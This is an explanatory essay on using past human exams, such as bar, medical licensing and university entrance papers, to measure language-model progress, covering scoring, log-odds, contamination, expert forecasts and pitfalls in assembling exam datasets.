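# Using past human exams to track the progress of language models

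## How human exams came to be used as a measure of language models

Universities, licensing boards and governments use standardised exams to decide who may study or practise medicine or law. They set new questions every year or so, and many of them publish the old ones. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Since about 2022, the better models have been able to read exam questions and answer them in the form that candidates use, so researchers, companies and journalists give them old exams and report the marks. Repeating this for each new model produces a series of scores that seems to show progress in units outsiders already understand. Most people have some idea of what it takes to pass a bar exam, but hardly anybody outside the field knows what it takes to do well on the tests that AI researchers build.

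Rising scores on successive years' exams don't necessarily show that models are improving. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and researchers give each model that year's medical licensing exam. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 models score 60%, 70% and 80%. The models may have got better, or the exams may have got easier, so that the 2023 model would also have scored 80% on the 2025 exam. The newest model may also have seen many of the questions in training because somebody had posted them online, a problem researchers call contamination. Any mixture of these could produce the same scores.

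### How a standardised exam works

An exam body starts with a blueprint, a plan that sets how many questions there will be on each subject and of each type. For a medical exam, it might set how many questions cover the heart, how many cover ethics, and how many include an X-ray to read. Writers then produce the questions, which testing specialists call items. The papers of one exam across several years make up an exam series. The blueprint is supposed to keep the mix of subjects and question types roughly steady as the items change from year to year.

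A candidate's raw score is the share of items or marks they get right. Nobody can write two papers of exactly equal difficulty, so many exam bodies convert raw scores into scaled scores, which are meant to represent the same performance whichever paper the candidate sat. This adjustment is called equating, and it requires data on how people did. A simple change of units can produce similar-looking scores without this adjustment. For the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate study, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. A model that gets 82.5% of the items right therefore scores 163 on a scale that ends at 170. Because the formula is the same for every paper, an easier paper still yields a higher score.

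An exam's pass mark can include more than one requirement, and it can change from year to year. In 2022 and 2023, the Korean medical licensing exam required at least 40% in each session and at least 60% overall, according to *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026). *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese licensing questions for eleven health professions, reports that the physicians' pass mark rose by 7.0 percentage points between 2021 and 2024, while the one for clinical laboratory technologists stayed at 60% in every year covered. A score that passed the physicians' exam in 2021 could therefore fail in 2024, so whether a model passed is a poor way to track progress over time.

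A percentile is the share of a named group of human candidates who scored lower. It depends on the group as much as on the exam-taker, and it can be very coarse. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US school pupils take for university credit, are graded from 1 to 5. About 15% of AP Biology candidates get a 5, so when GPT-4 got one, OpenAI could place it only between the 85th and 100th percentiles. Japanese schools prefer the T-score, or *hensachi*, which is 50 for the average candidate and goes up by ten for each standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) above the average.

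### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

The confusion between better models and easier papers has a compact mathematical form. The Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is a formula for the chance P that an exam-taker answers an item correctly. It needs the exam-taker's ability θ (theta) and the item's difficulty b, both on one scale:

P = e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b))

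Here e is the constant 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and the chance of a correct answer is one half. An exam-taker with ability 1 has a chance of 2.718/3.718, or about 73%, on an item of difficulty 0, and a chance of 0.368/1.368, or about 27%, on an item of difficulty 2.

The chance of a wrong answer is 1 − P, which works out at 1/(1 + e^(θ−b)). Dividing the chance of a right answer by the chance of a wrong one gives the odds, and the denominators cancel:

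P / (1 − P) = e^(θ−b)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides leaves

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

The left-hand side is the log-odds. On this scale ability and difficulty simply subtract.

If all items in a paper are assumed to be equally difficult, the invented scores of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to log-odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, so θ − b rose by 0.98 from the first year to the last. The models' ability may have risen by 0.98, the papers' difficulty may have fallen by 0.98, or both may have changed, with the rise in ability and the fall in difficulty adding up to 0.98. The scores would be the same in every case, and longer papers would only measure the same difference more precisely. To separate ability from difficulty, something has to stay fixed from one year to the next, such as a model that sat both papers.

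The formula is a simplification because it lets the chance of success approach zero on a hard enough item, whereas blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Analysts still use the log-odds scale to track model progress. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, from October 2024 to July 2026. The odds grew about 5.8-fold a year, a rise of about 1.76 in log-odds. The tasks stayed the same throughout, so their difficulty did not vary from year to year as it does with exam papers.

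### Machines that sat exams before language models

The idea of measuring AI with human exams predates the language models now tested this way. In 2011 Noriko Arai of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) started the Todai Robot Project, named after the University of Tokyo. According to NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*, the researchers wanted an AI to score high marks in the national admissions test by 2016 and pass the university's own entrance exam in 2021. They also wanted the project to provide an objective benchmark of how AI was advancing.

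"The robot" was a collection of separate programs. Teams from universities and companies each took on a subject, and the best result in each subject counted towards the total. In physics, people helped by rewriting the questions by hand in a formal notation the software could process.

The project's results include a real example of the problem in the invented case. NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016) gives the marks from a commercial mock version of the admissions test in two successive years. The robot's total rose from 511 to 525 out of 950, but the human average in the same tables rose more, from 416.4 to 437.8, and the robot's T-score fell from 57.8 to 57.1. A plot of the robot's raw totals alone would have shown an improvement. (The release also gives the 2016 average as 454.8, which is the sum of the eight subject averages, but the table's 437.8 fits the T-scores better.)

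In physics, by contrast, the human average fell from 49.4 to 45.8 while the robot's mark rose from 42 to 62, which raised its T-score from 46.5 to 59.0. This is much better evidence of a gain, although losses in the two mathematics papers offset it in the total. T-scores are also imperfect, because they change if a stronger or weaker group of people takes the mock exam.

In the United States, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence started Project Aristo in 2014 to build a system that could reliably answer school science questions. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) argued for using school exams to measure progress because they were written outside the AI community, unlike the field's usual tests, and allowed a comparison with people. The project's first system had scored below 50% even on questions for nine- and ten-year-olds.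 In 2016 the best AI system anywhere scored 59.3% on a Grade 8 science exam (about age 13 or 14). By 2019 Aristo scored 91.6% on New York State's Grade 8 science exam, but the two exams were different, so comparing the scores gives only a rough measure of the gain.

Aristo's 91.6% covers multiple-choice items without diagrams, which make up only about a quarter of the New York exam for Grade 8. Clark and colleagues tested Aristo carefully on these items, and never split an exam between training and testing. They also ran it on the 2017 to 2019 papers, which did not exist when the project began, and it averaged 93.3%. When they retrained one of its components on the answer options alone, it scored 38% across their full set of science questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The options therefore contained some clues to the answers, but far too few to explain Aristo's score.

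Aristo combined eight solvers, some of which searched text or reasoned over stored facts. By the end, its language-model components accounted for most of its performance. The Todai Robot changed in the same way. In 2019 a team at the telecoms company NTT used deep learning, along with methods for particular question types, to score 185 out of 200 on the national English paper. Without its own additional techniques, the team would have scored 154.

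### The exam results of 2022 and 2023

Later systems used one general model for every subject instead of subject teams and hand-built solvers. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a complete practice version of the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. With the best prompt and settings, it answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and reached a passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. They expected a language model to pass that part of the exam in the near future.

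They did not wait long. In March 2023 OpenAI published its report on GPT-4, with a table of results on 34 exams, exam sections and contests. A selection:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law school (out of 180) | 149 | 163 |
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 147 | 163 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
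| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

GPT-4's bar exam result became the best known. OpenAI put it at about the 90th percentile of candidates, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts that a reanalysis by Martínez lowered that figure considerably. GPT-4's weaker results received less attention. It was no better than its predecessor at writing about literature, and on the AMC 10 both models scored below the 37.5 marks a candidate would get for leaving all 25 questions blank, at 1.5 marks each.

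The comparison in the table was sounder than the invented case in one respect: both models took the same exams, so easier exams cannot explain the gaps between their scores. Leaked questions could explain them. OpenAI scored each exam again without the questions it had found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores. Its staff used recent public exam papers and practice exams from commercial study books rather than live sittings, and they approximated the official scoring with whatever conversion charts they could find, including one from a test-preparation site.

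Later that spring, Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, assembled 1,149 tests for professional certificates, from cloud computing and nursing to wine tasting, and counted any score above 70% as a pass. GPT-3 passed 39% of them. They also reported that, across several OpenAI models, the median score rose from 40% for Babbage, an early model, to 100% for Turbo, the GPT-3.5 version then on sale, in "less than a few years".

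The 40-to-100 comparison is striking, but it deserves less weight than it seems to. It appears with the results for a group of 49 especially hard certificates, for which Noever and Ciolino used synthetic questions rather than real ones. Babbage was also not the best model of its time. They say Davinci was the best available in 2022, so part of the gap reflects the difference between a weak model and a strong one rather than progress over time. The larger collection has a different weakness, because it spreads 5,197 questions over about 1,100 practice exams, fewer than five each on average. On a five-question exam, someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly will get four or more right, and so "pass", about 19% of the time.

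### Where the scores stand in 2026

Models have since surpassed all of these results. On MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the best score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in 2026, according to *From Small to Large* (2026), and even a small model with nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%. Models have also passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, five years after the Todai Robot researchers' target date. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on the 2026 exam for the science stream that leads to medicine, while the best human candidate scored 453. Instructors from a cram-school company graded the model's answers. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance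 exams* notes that ChatGPT had failed all of the university's entrance exams in 2024.

In November 2026 a South Korean student, Gu Yu-gyeom, ran the newest models on the national university entrance exam just after the questions and answers came out. 이 (2026) reports in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* that, without search or a calculator, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 450 out of 450, and two of Anthropic's Claude models scored 449.3. This was an unofficial test by one person, but a newspaper reporter got a similar result in a separate trial. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics questions, and it answered all 74 correctly, though it could run code and Gu's models could not. The free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of the 46 mathematics items in Jung's trial, leaving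 12 unconfirmed, so a product's name is not enough to predict its score.

Scores like these bring the best models to the ceiling, the region near full marks where a test can no longer distinguish between strong exam-takers. On a log-odds scale, a perfect score is infinite because calculating it means dividing by a zero chance of error. An exam can still separate weaker models after the best ones reach the ceiling. On the same Korean exam, LG's K-Exaone 2.5 scored 414.7 and a model from the telecoms company KT scored 352.8.

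Using exam scores to track progress from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026 raises three questions: whether the exams were comparable in coverage and difficulty, whether the model had met the questions or close copies of them in training, and whether a score means the same for a model as for a person. The third is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Examiners can use a few hundred items to test knowledge of a whole profession because people who answer those items well usually know a good deal more. Clark and colleagues did not claim that Aristo answered questions as a person would. In *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell said of a machine's result on a human test, "It doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human."

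## Deciding whether an exam suits the purpose

Anyone who wants a record of AI progress can use exams written for people or tests written for machines, which researchers call benchmarks. One reason to prefer exams is that their authors are independent. A medical board writes questions to find out who is fit to practise, and it gains nothing when a language model does well or badly. Benchmarks come from AI researchers, who mostly write them around whatever the field is working on at the time. According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), this leaves out many skills that matter at work, along with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for current systems. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs international tests of pupils and adults.)

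Exam bodies also do expensive work that researchers can use for free. They write new questions every year, so there is always a recent exam that older models cannot have seen. They check their answer keys carefully, because a candidate who loses a licence over a wrong key will complain. Thousands of people sit each exam under supervision, which provides human results to compare with the model's. Some exams have decades of past papers, which researchers can give to both old and new models.

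Exam scores are also easier for the public to understand than most benchmark results. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of an OpenAI model scoring 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which means little to anyone outside the field. Human performance is a stable basis for comparison, too. Across 19 countries and economies, the OECD found that adults' literacy skills had changed only marginally over 13 to 18 years.

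The designers of a purpose-built test can keep its items secret and make it hard enough to leave plenty of room above today's best model. They can also include tasks people do at work, which a written exam mostly can't reproduce. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a language model write practical exams based on a US government database of job tasks, such as working out how much tax a client owes. The same model wrote the answer key and a program to mark the submissions. The leading models' median scores were between 65% and 79%, which left room for improvement, and anyone can generate harder exams later at little cost.

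Generating new exams has its own weaknesses. The database lists 2,058 core tasks for the chosen business, management and computing occupations, but only 149 (7%) suited a text-only exam without software tools. The method discards any exam whose own answer key scores below 99% after three attempts, which ensures that the key agrees with the marking program but doesn't show that the key is right. A newly generated exam also has no human results until somebody pays people to sit it.

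del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler did find fast progress: models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those released in 2025 averaged 66%. All the models took the same exams, but each year's average depends on the mix of small and large models in the sample, so the 26-point rise is a rough guide to how fast the best models improved.

A benchmark with fixed items stays equally difficult, but the items spread online and models eventually master them. Exams use new items every year, which limits leaks but lets the difficulty drift. The purpose of the scores determines which problem is worse.

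### Matching the exam to the question

A hospital choosing between five models this year could give them all the latest medical licensing exam. It wouldn't need to know whether the exam is harder than last year's or how people did on it, because all five models would face the same questions. The exam does need to be one the models haven't seen, with enough questions to tell them apart, and hard enough that they don't all get full marks. The Korean university entrance exam of November 2026 would be too easy, since two of the leading models got full marks on it.

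Measuring the pace of progress is harder. If every model takes the same exam, the difficulty stays constant, but newer models have had more chances to train on the questions. If each model takes the exam from its own year, leaks are less of a problem, but the analyst has to correct for changes in difficulty, which requires a stable exam blueprint and detailed human results. Either way, the exam has to be easy enough for the oldest model to score above chance and hard enough for the newest to get some questions wrong.

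What an exam shows about models compared with people depends on who took it. Candidates for a medical licence have studied for years, and most candidates for university entrance are teenagers. For comparisons with adults in general, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) is much better. Its first round tested about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies.

Forecasting how AI will affect a profession requires the closest match between test and work. Teachers, for example, have to keep order in a noisy classroom, and *From PISA to AI* points out that a model's high marks on school tests are little evidence that it could do that. If a model fails a licensing exam badly, there is good reason to doubt that it could do the job. A pass is much weaker evidence that it could, partly because an exam may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. Even a perfect test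 of ability would leave out cost, regulation and public acceptance, which the OECD lists among the factors that decide whether employers adopt AI. A purpose-built test of real tasks is usually the better choice here, with exam results as supporting evidence.

### Criteria for choosing an exam

Ideally, the exam body publishes item-level human statistics, meaning the share of candidates who got each item right. An average for the whole paper can show that people did worse this year, but not which items were responsible. Item-level statistics exist for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school survey. *Can generative AI and ChatGPT break human supremacy in mathematics* (Kaya and Yavuz) used the percentages of students giving each response to 60 of its mathematics items, and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o outperformed most students on individual items. The released items from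 PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, come with a difficulty rating but only limited information about how students did, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023).

The exam body should also release the papers officially. An official paper has the exact wording, the original images, the final answer key and a known publication date. Papers that candidates have reconstructed from memory may have none of these.

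A stable blueprint matters when scores cover several years. The first round of PIAAC, for example, tested literacy, numeracy and "problem solving in technology-rich environments", but the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists adaptive problem solving as the third subject. Anyone tracking an overall average would be comparing different tests. Literacy and numeracy are in both rounds, so it makes more sense to track each of them separately.

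How many items are enough? If a model has the same chance p of getting each of n items right, and the items are independent, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, the standard error of its score is 5.7 percentage points on a 50-item paper and 2.0 points on a 400-item paper. The difference between scores on two papers has a larger standard error because both scores vary by chance. It is about 8 points for the shorter papers and just under 3 for the longer ones. A rise from 80% to 85% between two 50-item papers could therefore easily be luck, and even on 400-item papers it would be less than two standard errors. Pooling several years' papers reduces the standard error.

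The last criterion is headroom. If the best current model already scores 95%, no future model can score more than 5 points higher, however much better it is. An exam like that may still be useful to measure past progress.

A national licensing exam with published papers, such as Japan's exam for physicians, does fairly well on these criteria. Medical exams can have hundreds of items, and their blueprints tend to change slowly because what a doctor must know does too. The usual weakness is the human data, since exam bodies are much more likely to publish pass marks than results for each item. Pass marks are a poor substitute because a rise could reflect easier papers, stronger candidates or stricter standards. Headroom is also running out, judging by the best scores on MedQA's US-style questions. This kind of exam is probably best for measuring progress between about 2022 and 2026.

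A university entrance exam is better known to the public, and its many candidates make human comparisons easy. But each subject may have only a few dozen items, and models already score close to the maximum on the multiple-choice papers. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* reports that ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects of Japan's unified entrance exam in January 2026, with full marks in nine. On the University of Tokyo's own exam, it got full marks in mathematics and 90% in English, but only 25% on the world history essays. The essays therefore left plenty of room to measure improvement, but they need qualified people to mark them consistently from one year to the next.

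Outsiders never see the papers for some exams, such as the US medical licensing exam. Researchers without access have to use imitations such as MedQA, and they can't tell how closely these match the real exam in any given year. Secrecy lets the exam body reuse items, which holds their difficulty constant, and the body also knows how people did on each one. It could run a very good tracking study if it were willing to, although nobody else could check the results. The OECD was in much the same position with PIAAC, because it owned the items and could show them to anyone it chose.

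### Two rounds of expert judgement on PIAAC

In 2016 no computer system could sit the whole of PIAAC, so OECD researchers asked 11 computer scientists whether the technology of the time could answer each item. The researchers repeated the exercise in 2021 with 11 experts, six of whom had taken part the first time. The experts answered yes, no or maybe for each of 57 literacy items and 56 numeracy items. They had to imagine a team with a million dollars and one year to adapt existing techniques to the test. The OECD counted an item as solvable if more experts said yes than no.

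On that measure, AI could solve 55% of the literacy items in 2016 and 80% in 2021. PIAAC sorts its items into levels of difficulty, and the gains were largest on the hardest ones:

| Literacy items that most experts thought AI could solve | All experts, 2016 | All experts, 2021 | The six who judged both times, 2016 | The same six, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 33% | 76% |
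| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 22% | 78% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 48% | 85% |

Both panels rated the same items, and the six experts who took part both times reported an even larger gain than the full groups did, which suggests that the rise did not come just from a more optimistic second panel. PIAAC also places people and items on the same levels, so the AI estimate can be compared with adults' results. Someone at Level 3 gets about 67% of the literacy test right, compared with the estimated 80% for AI, and about 90% of adults in the participating OECD countries were at Level 3 or below.

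In numeracy, by contrast, AI's estimated score fell by 14 points, to 66%, mainly because the experts had different machines in mind. Those who imagined one general system that could also handle similar items outside the test gave much lower ratings than those who imagined a separate program for each type of item. Vasile Rus, one of the six returning experts, gave AI an average rating of 70% in 2016 but 2% in 2021, explaining that he was now assuming a more general system.

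Five of the 11 experts in 2021 rated AI poorly on almost every numeracy item, and four rated it highly on most of them. The panel was so divided that a single vote often decided whether an item counted as solvable. On the average numeracy item, the majority included only 62% of the experts who gave a definite answer, compared with 78% in literacy. Even the direction of the trend depended on who was voting. The six returning experts, taken alone, saw an improvement in numeracy too, from 54% to 93% at Level 3 and from 20% to 60% on the hardest items.

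The OECD researchers tried to fix this with a four-hour discussion, but none of the 11 experts changed a rating afterwards. In September 2022 they recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI and gave them clearer instructions. The specialists understood what kind of system to imagine but still disagreed, this time over whether to count the progress they expected during the year of development. Fixed items were not enough to produce a reliable trend because the experts were not all rating the same imaginary system. Testing a real model removes most of that ambiguity.

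The exercise also revealed an item that tested the wrong thing. It asked people to count packaged bottles in a photograph, which most adults find easy. The experts gave AI its lowest rating on this item because image-recognition software would miss the many bottles hidden by the packaging, not because the counting was difficult.

### The forecast for 2026

For every literacy and numeracy item, a majority of the 2021 panel expected AI to be able to solve it by 2026, and the four specialists agreed about numeracy. This was a big change from 2016, when three of the experts had forecast that by 2026 AI would solve 80% of the hardest literacy items and only 40% of the hardest numeracy items. The 100% forecast in 2021 shows only majority agreement, however, and a sizeable minority could have doubted every item.

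No one appears to have published results for a current model on the PIAAC items, so the forecast is difficult to check directly. The best substitute is PISA, which the OECD gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 soon after the experts had finished. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 got 73% of the reading items and 66% of the science items right, while GPT-4 got 85% and 84%. Both beat the average student in those subjects. In mathematics, the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* gives 35% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4, compared with 51% for students.

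In *ChatGPT and PISA*, Andreas Schleicher of the OECD's education directorate instead says the mathematics score rose from 28% to 46%, and dates the first result to March 2022, not November 2022. The gain is therefore either 5 points in four months or 18 points in a year, depending on the source. Different sets of items or different versions of the model could explain the discrepancy. It shows how easily a trend becomes unusable when the people who report it don't record exactly which model was tested on which items, and when.

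By 2023, AI had made good progress toward the literacy forecast but still had much to improve in numeracy. Models had improved a lot by 2026. The best of them earned full marks on the Korean entrance exam, which is far harder than most of PIAAC, so they could very likely answer essentially all the literacy items.

Numeracy is less certain, because many PIAAC items depend on a photograph, map or graph, and earlier models often had trouble with pictures. On *PISA-Bench* (2025), a set of PISA items for models that can process images, models had high error rates in spatial and geometric reasoning. In *Seeing Is Solving*, the best reasoning models scored only in the mid-50s on 376 school mathematics items that nobody could solve without the figure. Today's models are stronger, and the forecast allowed a year and a million dollars for adapting them to the test. It was probably right about numeracy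 as well, but somebody should check by running models on the items.

### Why the OECD moved away from human tests

The OECD had already begun to doubt that polling experts about exam items was worth the effort. In 2022 its researchers tried a much larger panel for 20 PISA science items. They contacted 189 computer scientists, of whom 33 completed the survey, and money was an important incentive. The ratings were similar to those of a group of 12 experts. GPT-3.5 later attempted 16 of the items and got 12 right. The experts had given high ratings to 11 of those 12, but had also rated two of the four it failed as more likely than not to be solvable. They predicted its performance fairly well, although 16 items is a very small test. But there is much less reason to spend months asking experts how a model would do when it can be tested on the items directly, and the OECD decided to make more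 use of direct tests.

Its next project stopped using exam scores as the main measure. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) sets out nine scales for abilities such as language, creativity and problem solving. Each has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. Thirty specialists helped place AI on the scales, using benchmarks, competitions and, where no good test existed, their own judgement. PISA and PIAAC have only a small role, mainly as inspiration for new tests designed for AI.

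This makes sense for an organisation that advises governments on jobs and schools. Those governments need to know about social skills, physical skills and judgement, which literacy and numeracy tests barely measure. People who write tests for humans also assume that test-takers have the abilities nearly everyone shares, as the bottle item showed.

For measuring the pace of progress, though, the new scales are worse than an exam. They have only five levels, so a model could improve a great deal without moving up one. The ratings also take a long time to produce, whereas a researcher with an old exam paper can test a new model on the day it comes out. The ratings published in June 2025 left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which the OECD planned to add in early 2026.

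The OECD still sees a use for formal tests. It planned a workshop in 2026 on where new ones would be most useful, and planned to start developing them in 2027. In the long term, it aims to set up an independent testing programme for AI, covering the levels of its scales that existing benchmarks don't measure well.

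## Assembling the papers and running the models

After choosing an exam, a researcher has to obtain its papers, convert them to a format models can read, and give them to every model in the same way. Choices at this stage can shift a score by 15 percentage points or more, as much as a new generation of models sometimes gains.

### Where the papers come from

The best source of past exams is the body that sets them. Japan's health ministry, for example, released the questions and answers of the 2025 physicians' exam in April of that year, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. An official question paper may lack an official answer key, so *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), which tests models on Indian legal exams, includes a year's multiple-choice paper only if both are available. This rule leaves gaps in a series, but using an unreliable key would do more harm.

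Some official exam papers differ too much from the rest to belong in the same series. Taiwan's neurology board exam had 245 items every year from 2018 to 2024. Earlier papers had between 214 and 230 items, of which 60 to 159 belonged to sets, each about a single case. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on the Taiwan Neurology Board Examinations (2018–2024)* therefore starts with the 2018 exam.

Other exam bodies release only mock exams. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, used 1,560 items from official mocks for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification. The real exam draws its questions at random from a pool, and its pass mark is secret, so they used pass marks that earlier researchers had estimated from online forums. The mocks for the first level dated from 2024, those for the second from 2025, and those for the third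 from 2022 to 2024, so an overall score can't be assigned to a single year. Mocks usually match the real exam closely in format and mix of subjects, but they may differ in difficulty.

Some of the question banks that candidates practise on contain real exam papers. *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty* uses the German medical exam of spring 2023, exported from AMBOSS, a commercial provider. Other banks contain imitations of real questions. China doesn't allow anyone to collect or publish questions from its exam for attending anaesthesiologists, so *From algorithms to operating room* uses a bank that the exam body designates for practice.

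A "2023 paper" from a question bank may therefore not be the paper that candidates sat in 2023, because the year might refer to the edition of the bank or the syllabus it follows. The publisher may also have corrected items, dropped some, or added new ones in the same style. Even careful researchers can leave doubt about what they used. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested models for *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* on 480 pharmacist licensing items from a guidance book labelled 2026. They explain that the book reproduces the full official exam of 2024, but elsewhere they call the same items "practice questions".

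Selecting items from a genuine paper can also change the result a great deal. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, reviewed 14 studies, five of which had tested GPT-4 on the original Chinese version of the 2022 exam:

| Items from the 2022 exam | Number of items | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete paper, one study | 600 | 72.7% |
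| Complete paper, another study | 600 | 73.7% |
| Set curated by researchers | 494 | 69.2% |
| Random sample | 160 | 81.3% |
| Set selected by hand | 100 | 84% |

The two studies that used the complete paper report scores within a point of each other, while scores on the smaller sets range over 15 points. A new version of GPT-4 probably doesn't explain the spread, because the tests that produced 72.7%, 81.3% and 84% all took place on the ChatGPT website between late April and mid-May 2023. Chance doesn't fully explain it either. A random sample of 160 items from this paper has a standard error of about 3 points, and GPT-4 scored more than 8 points higher on the sample than on the full paper. Differences in prompts may have contributed. Plotting the 84% as GPT-4's score on the 2022 exam would badly overstate its performance.

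The least reliable papers are those that candidates reconstruct from memory. India's medical board doesn't release the questions or answers for its postgraduate entrance exam, so *ChatGPT Versus National Eligibility cum Entrance Test for Postgraduate (NEET PG)* took the 200 questions of the 2023 exam from education websites, which had probably got them from people who sat it. It checked the answers against medical literature and simplified the wording of a few questions. Candidates may forget the wrong options or the detail that made a question hard, and they may forget more in some years than in others, so recalled papers can give a rough idea of one model's ability but are a poor basis for tracking progress over time.

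### Alvorada-Bench and the items that get lost

Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, built a collection of 4,515 multiple-choice items from 126 sittings of five Brazilian university entrance exams:

| Exam | Years | Sittings | Items kept | Items per sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM (national exam) | 2010–2024 | 26 | 1,629 | 63 |
| FUVEST (University of São Paulo) | 1981–2025 | 32 | 1,303 | 41 |
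| UNICAMP (University of Campinas) | 2011–2025 | 15 | 716 | 48 |
| ITA (aeronautical engineering) | 2008–2024 | 46 | 720 | 16 |
| IME (military engineering) | 2017–2023 | 7 | 147 | 21 |

Godoy started with official PDFs and answer keys. Software extracted the text, found the start and end of each question from the numbering and the option letters, and matched each question to the key. A language model then went through the questions in batches and removed those that required a graph, map or diagram. The last step was to repair formatting and check that formulas were intact.

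The collection works well for comparing models. Twenty models answered the same items, and the best score rose from 73.6% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 94.6% for OpenAI's o3-pro about a year later.

The collection would work badly as a record of scores by exam year. Models averaged 86.2% on ENEM but only 68.1% on ITA and 61.4% on IME, so a pooled average would tend to fall in 2008, when the ITA papers begin, and again in 2017, when the IME papers begin, even if no exam had become harder. Each exam needs to be plotted separately, but the yearly scores would be noisy. With about 16 items per ITA sitting, a score of 80% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

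Removing items with images also affects some years more than others. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025), a separate collection of multiple-choice questions from the São Paulo and Campinas exams, reports images in 67 of 180 items in 2018 (37%), 90 of 180 in 2019 (50%), and 85 of 234 in 2021 (36%). The share stayed at about 46% from 2022 to 2025.

Questions with images are harder for models. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, got 85.2% on questions without images and 70.1% on questions with them, even when it received written descriptions of the pictures. If those rates held in every year, dropping the image questions would raise its score by 5.6 points in 2018 and 7.6 in 2019. The choice of which questions to include can also reverse a ranking. Sabiá-3 beat GPT-4o by 4.5 points on the questions without images but lost by 1.7 on those with images.

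Some items include an image that isn't needed to answer them. GPT-4o answered 68.3% of the image items correctly without the image or a description of it. A rule that removes every item with an image therefore removes many that a text-only model could answer. Godoy's rule, which removes only items that need the image, keeps more of the exam but relies on a language model to judge which items those are. If next year's filter uses a different model, it may keep a different kind of item. The researcher should publish the list of removed items and run the same filter on every year's paper.

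Current models can read images, so there is much less reason to drop questions that include them. For a series that goes back to text-only models, it makes sense to report two scores: one on the text questions for all models, and one on the complete paper for models that can take it. Reweighting the text questions to match the exam's blueprint can partly correct for the missing image questions, but it can't measure skills that only those questions tested.

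Multiple-choice collections also leave out written questions. The São Paulo and Campinas exams both have a second phase with written answers, which Alvorada-Bench omits. The third CFA level includes short essays that Yao and colleagues didn't use. Leaving such questions out reduces how much further improvement an exam can measure.

Voided items are a smaller problem. Exam bodies sometimes find after the exam that a question had no correct answer or had two. Spain's exam for medical specialties has 200 items, plus 10 in reserve to replace disputed ones, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*. A researcher who downloads a provisional key on the day of the exam may mark models against answers that the exam body later withdraws. Researchers can avoid this by using the final key, and they should record how many items counted each year.

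Careless copying introduces errors that weren't in the original exam. For *Medmarks* (2026), physicians reviewed samples from widely used medical collections and found questions about a missing photograph or heart trace, and one whose four options were only the letters A, B, C and D. Even a perfect model can only guess at these questions, so they lower the highest score it can expect.

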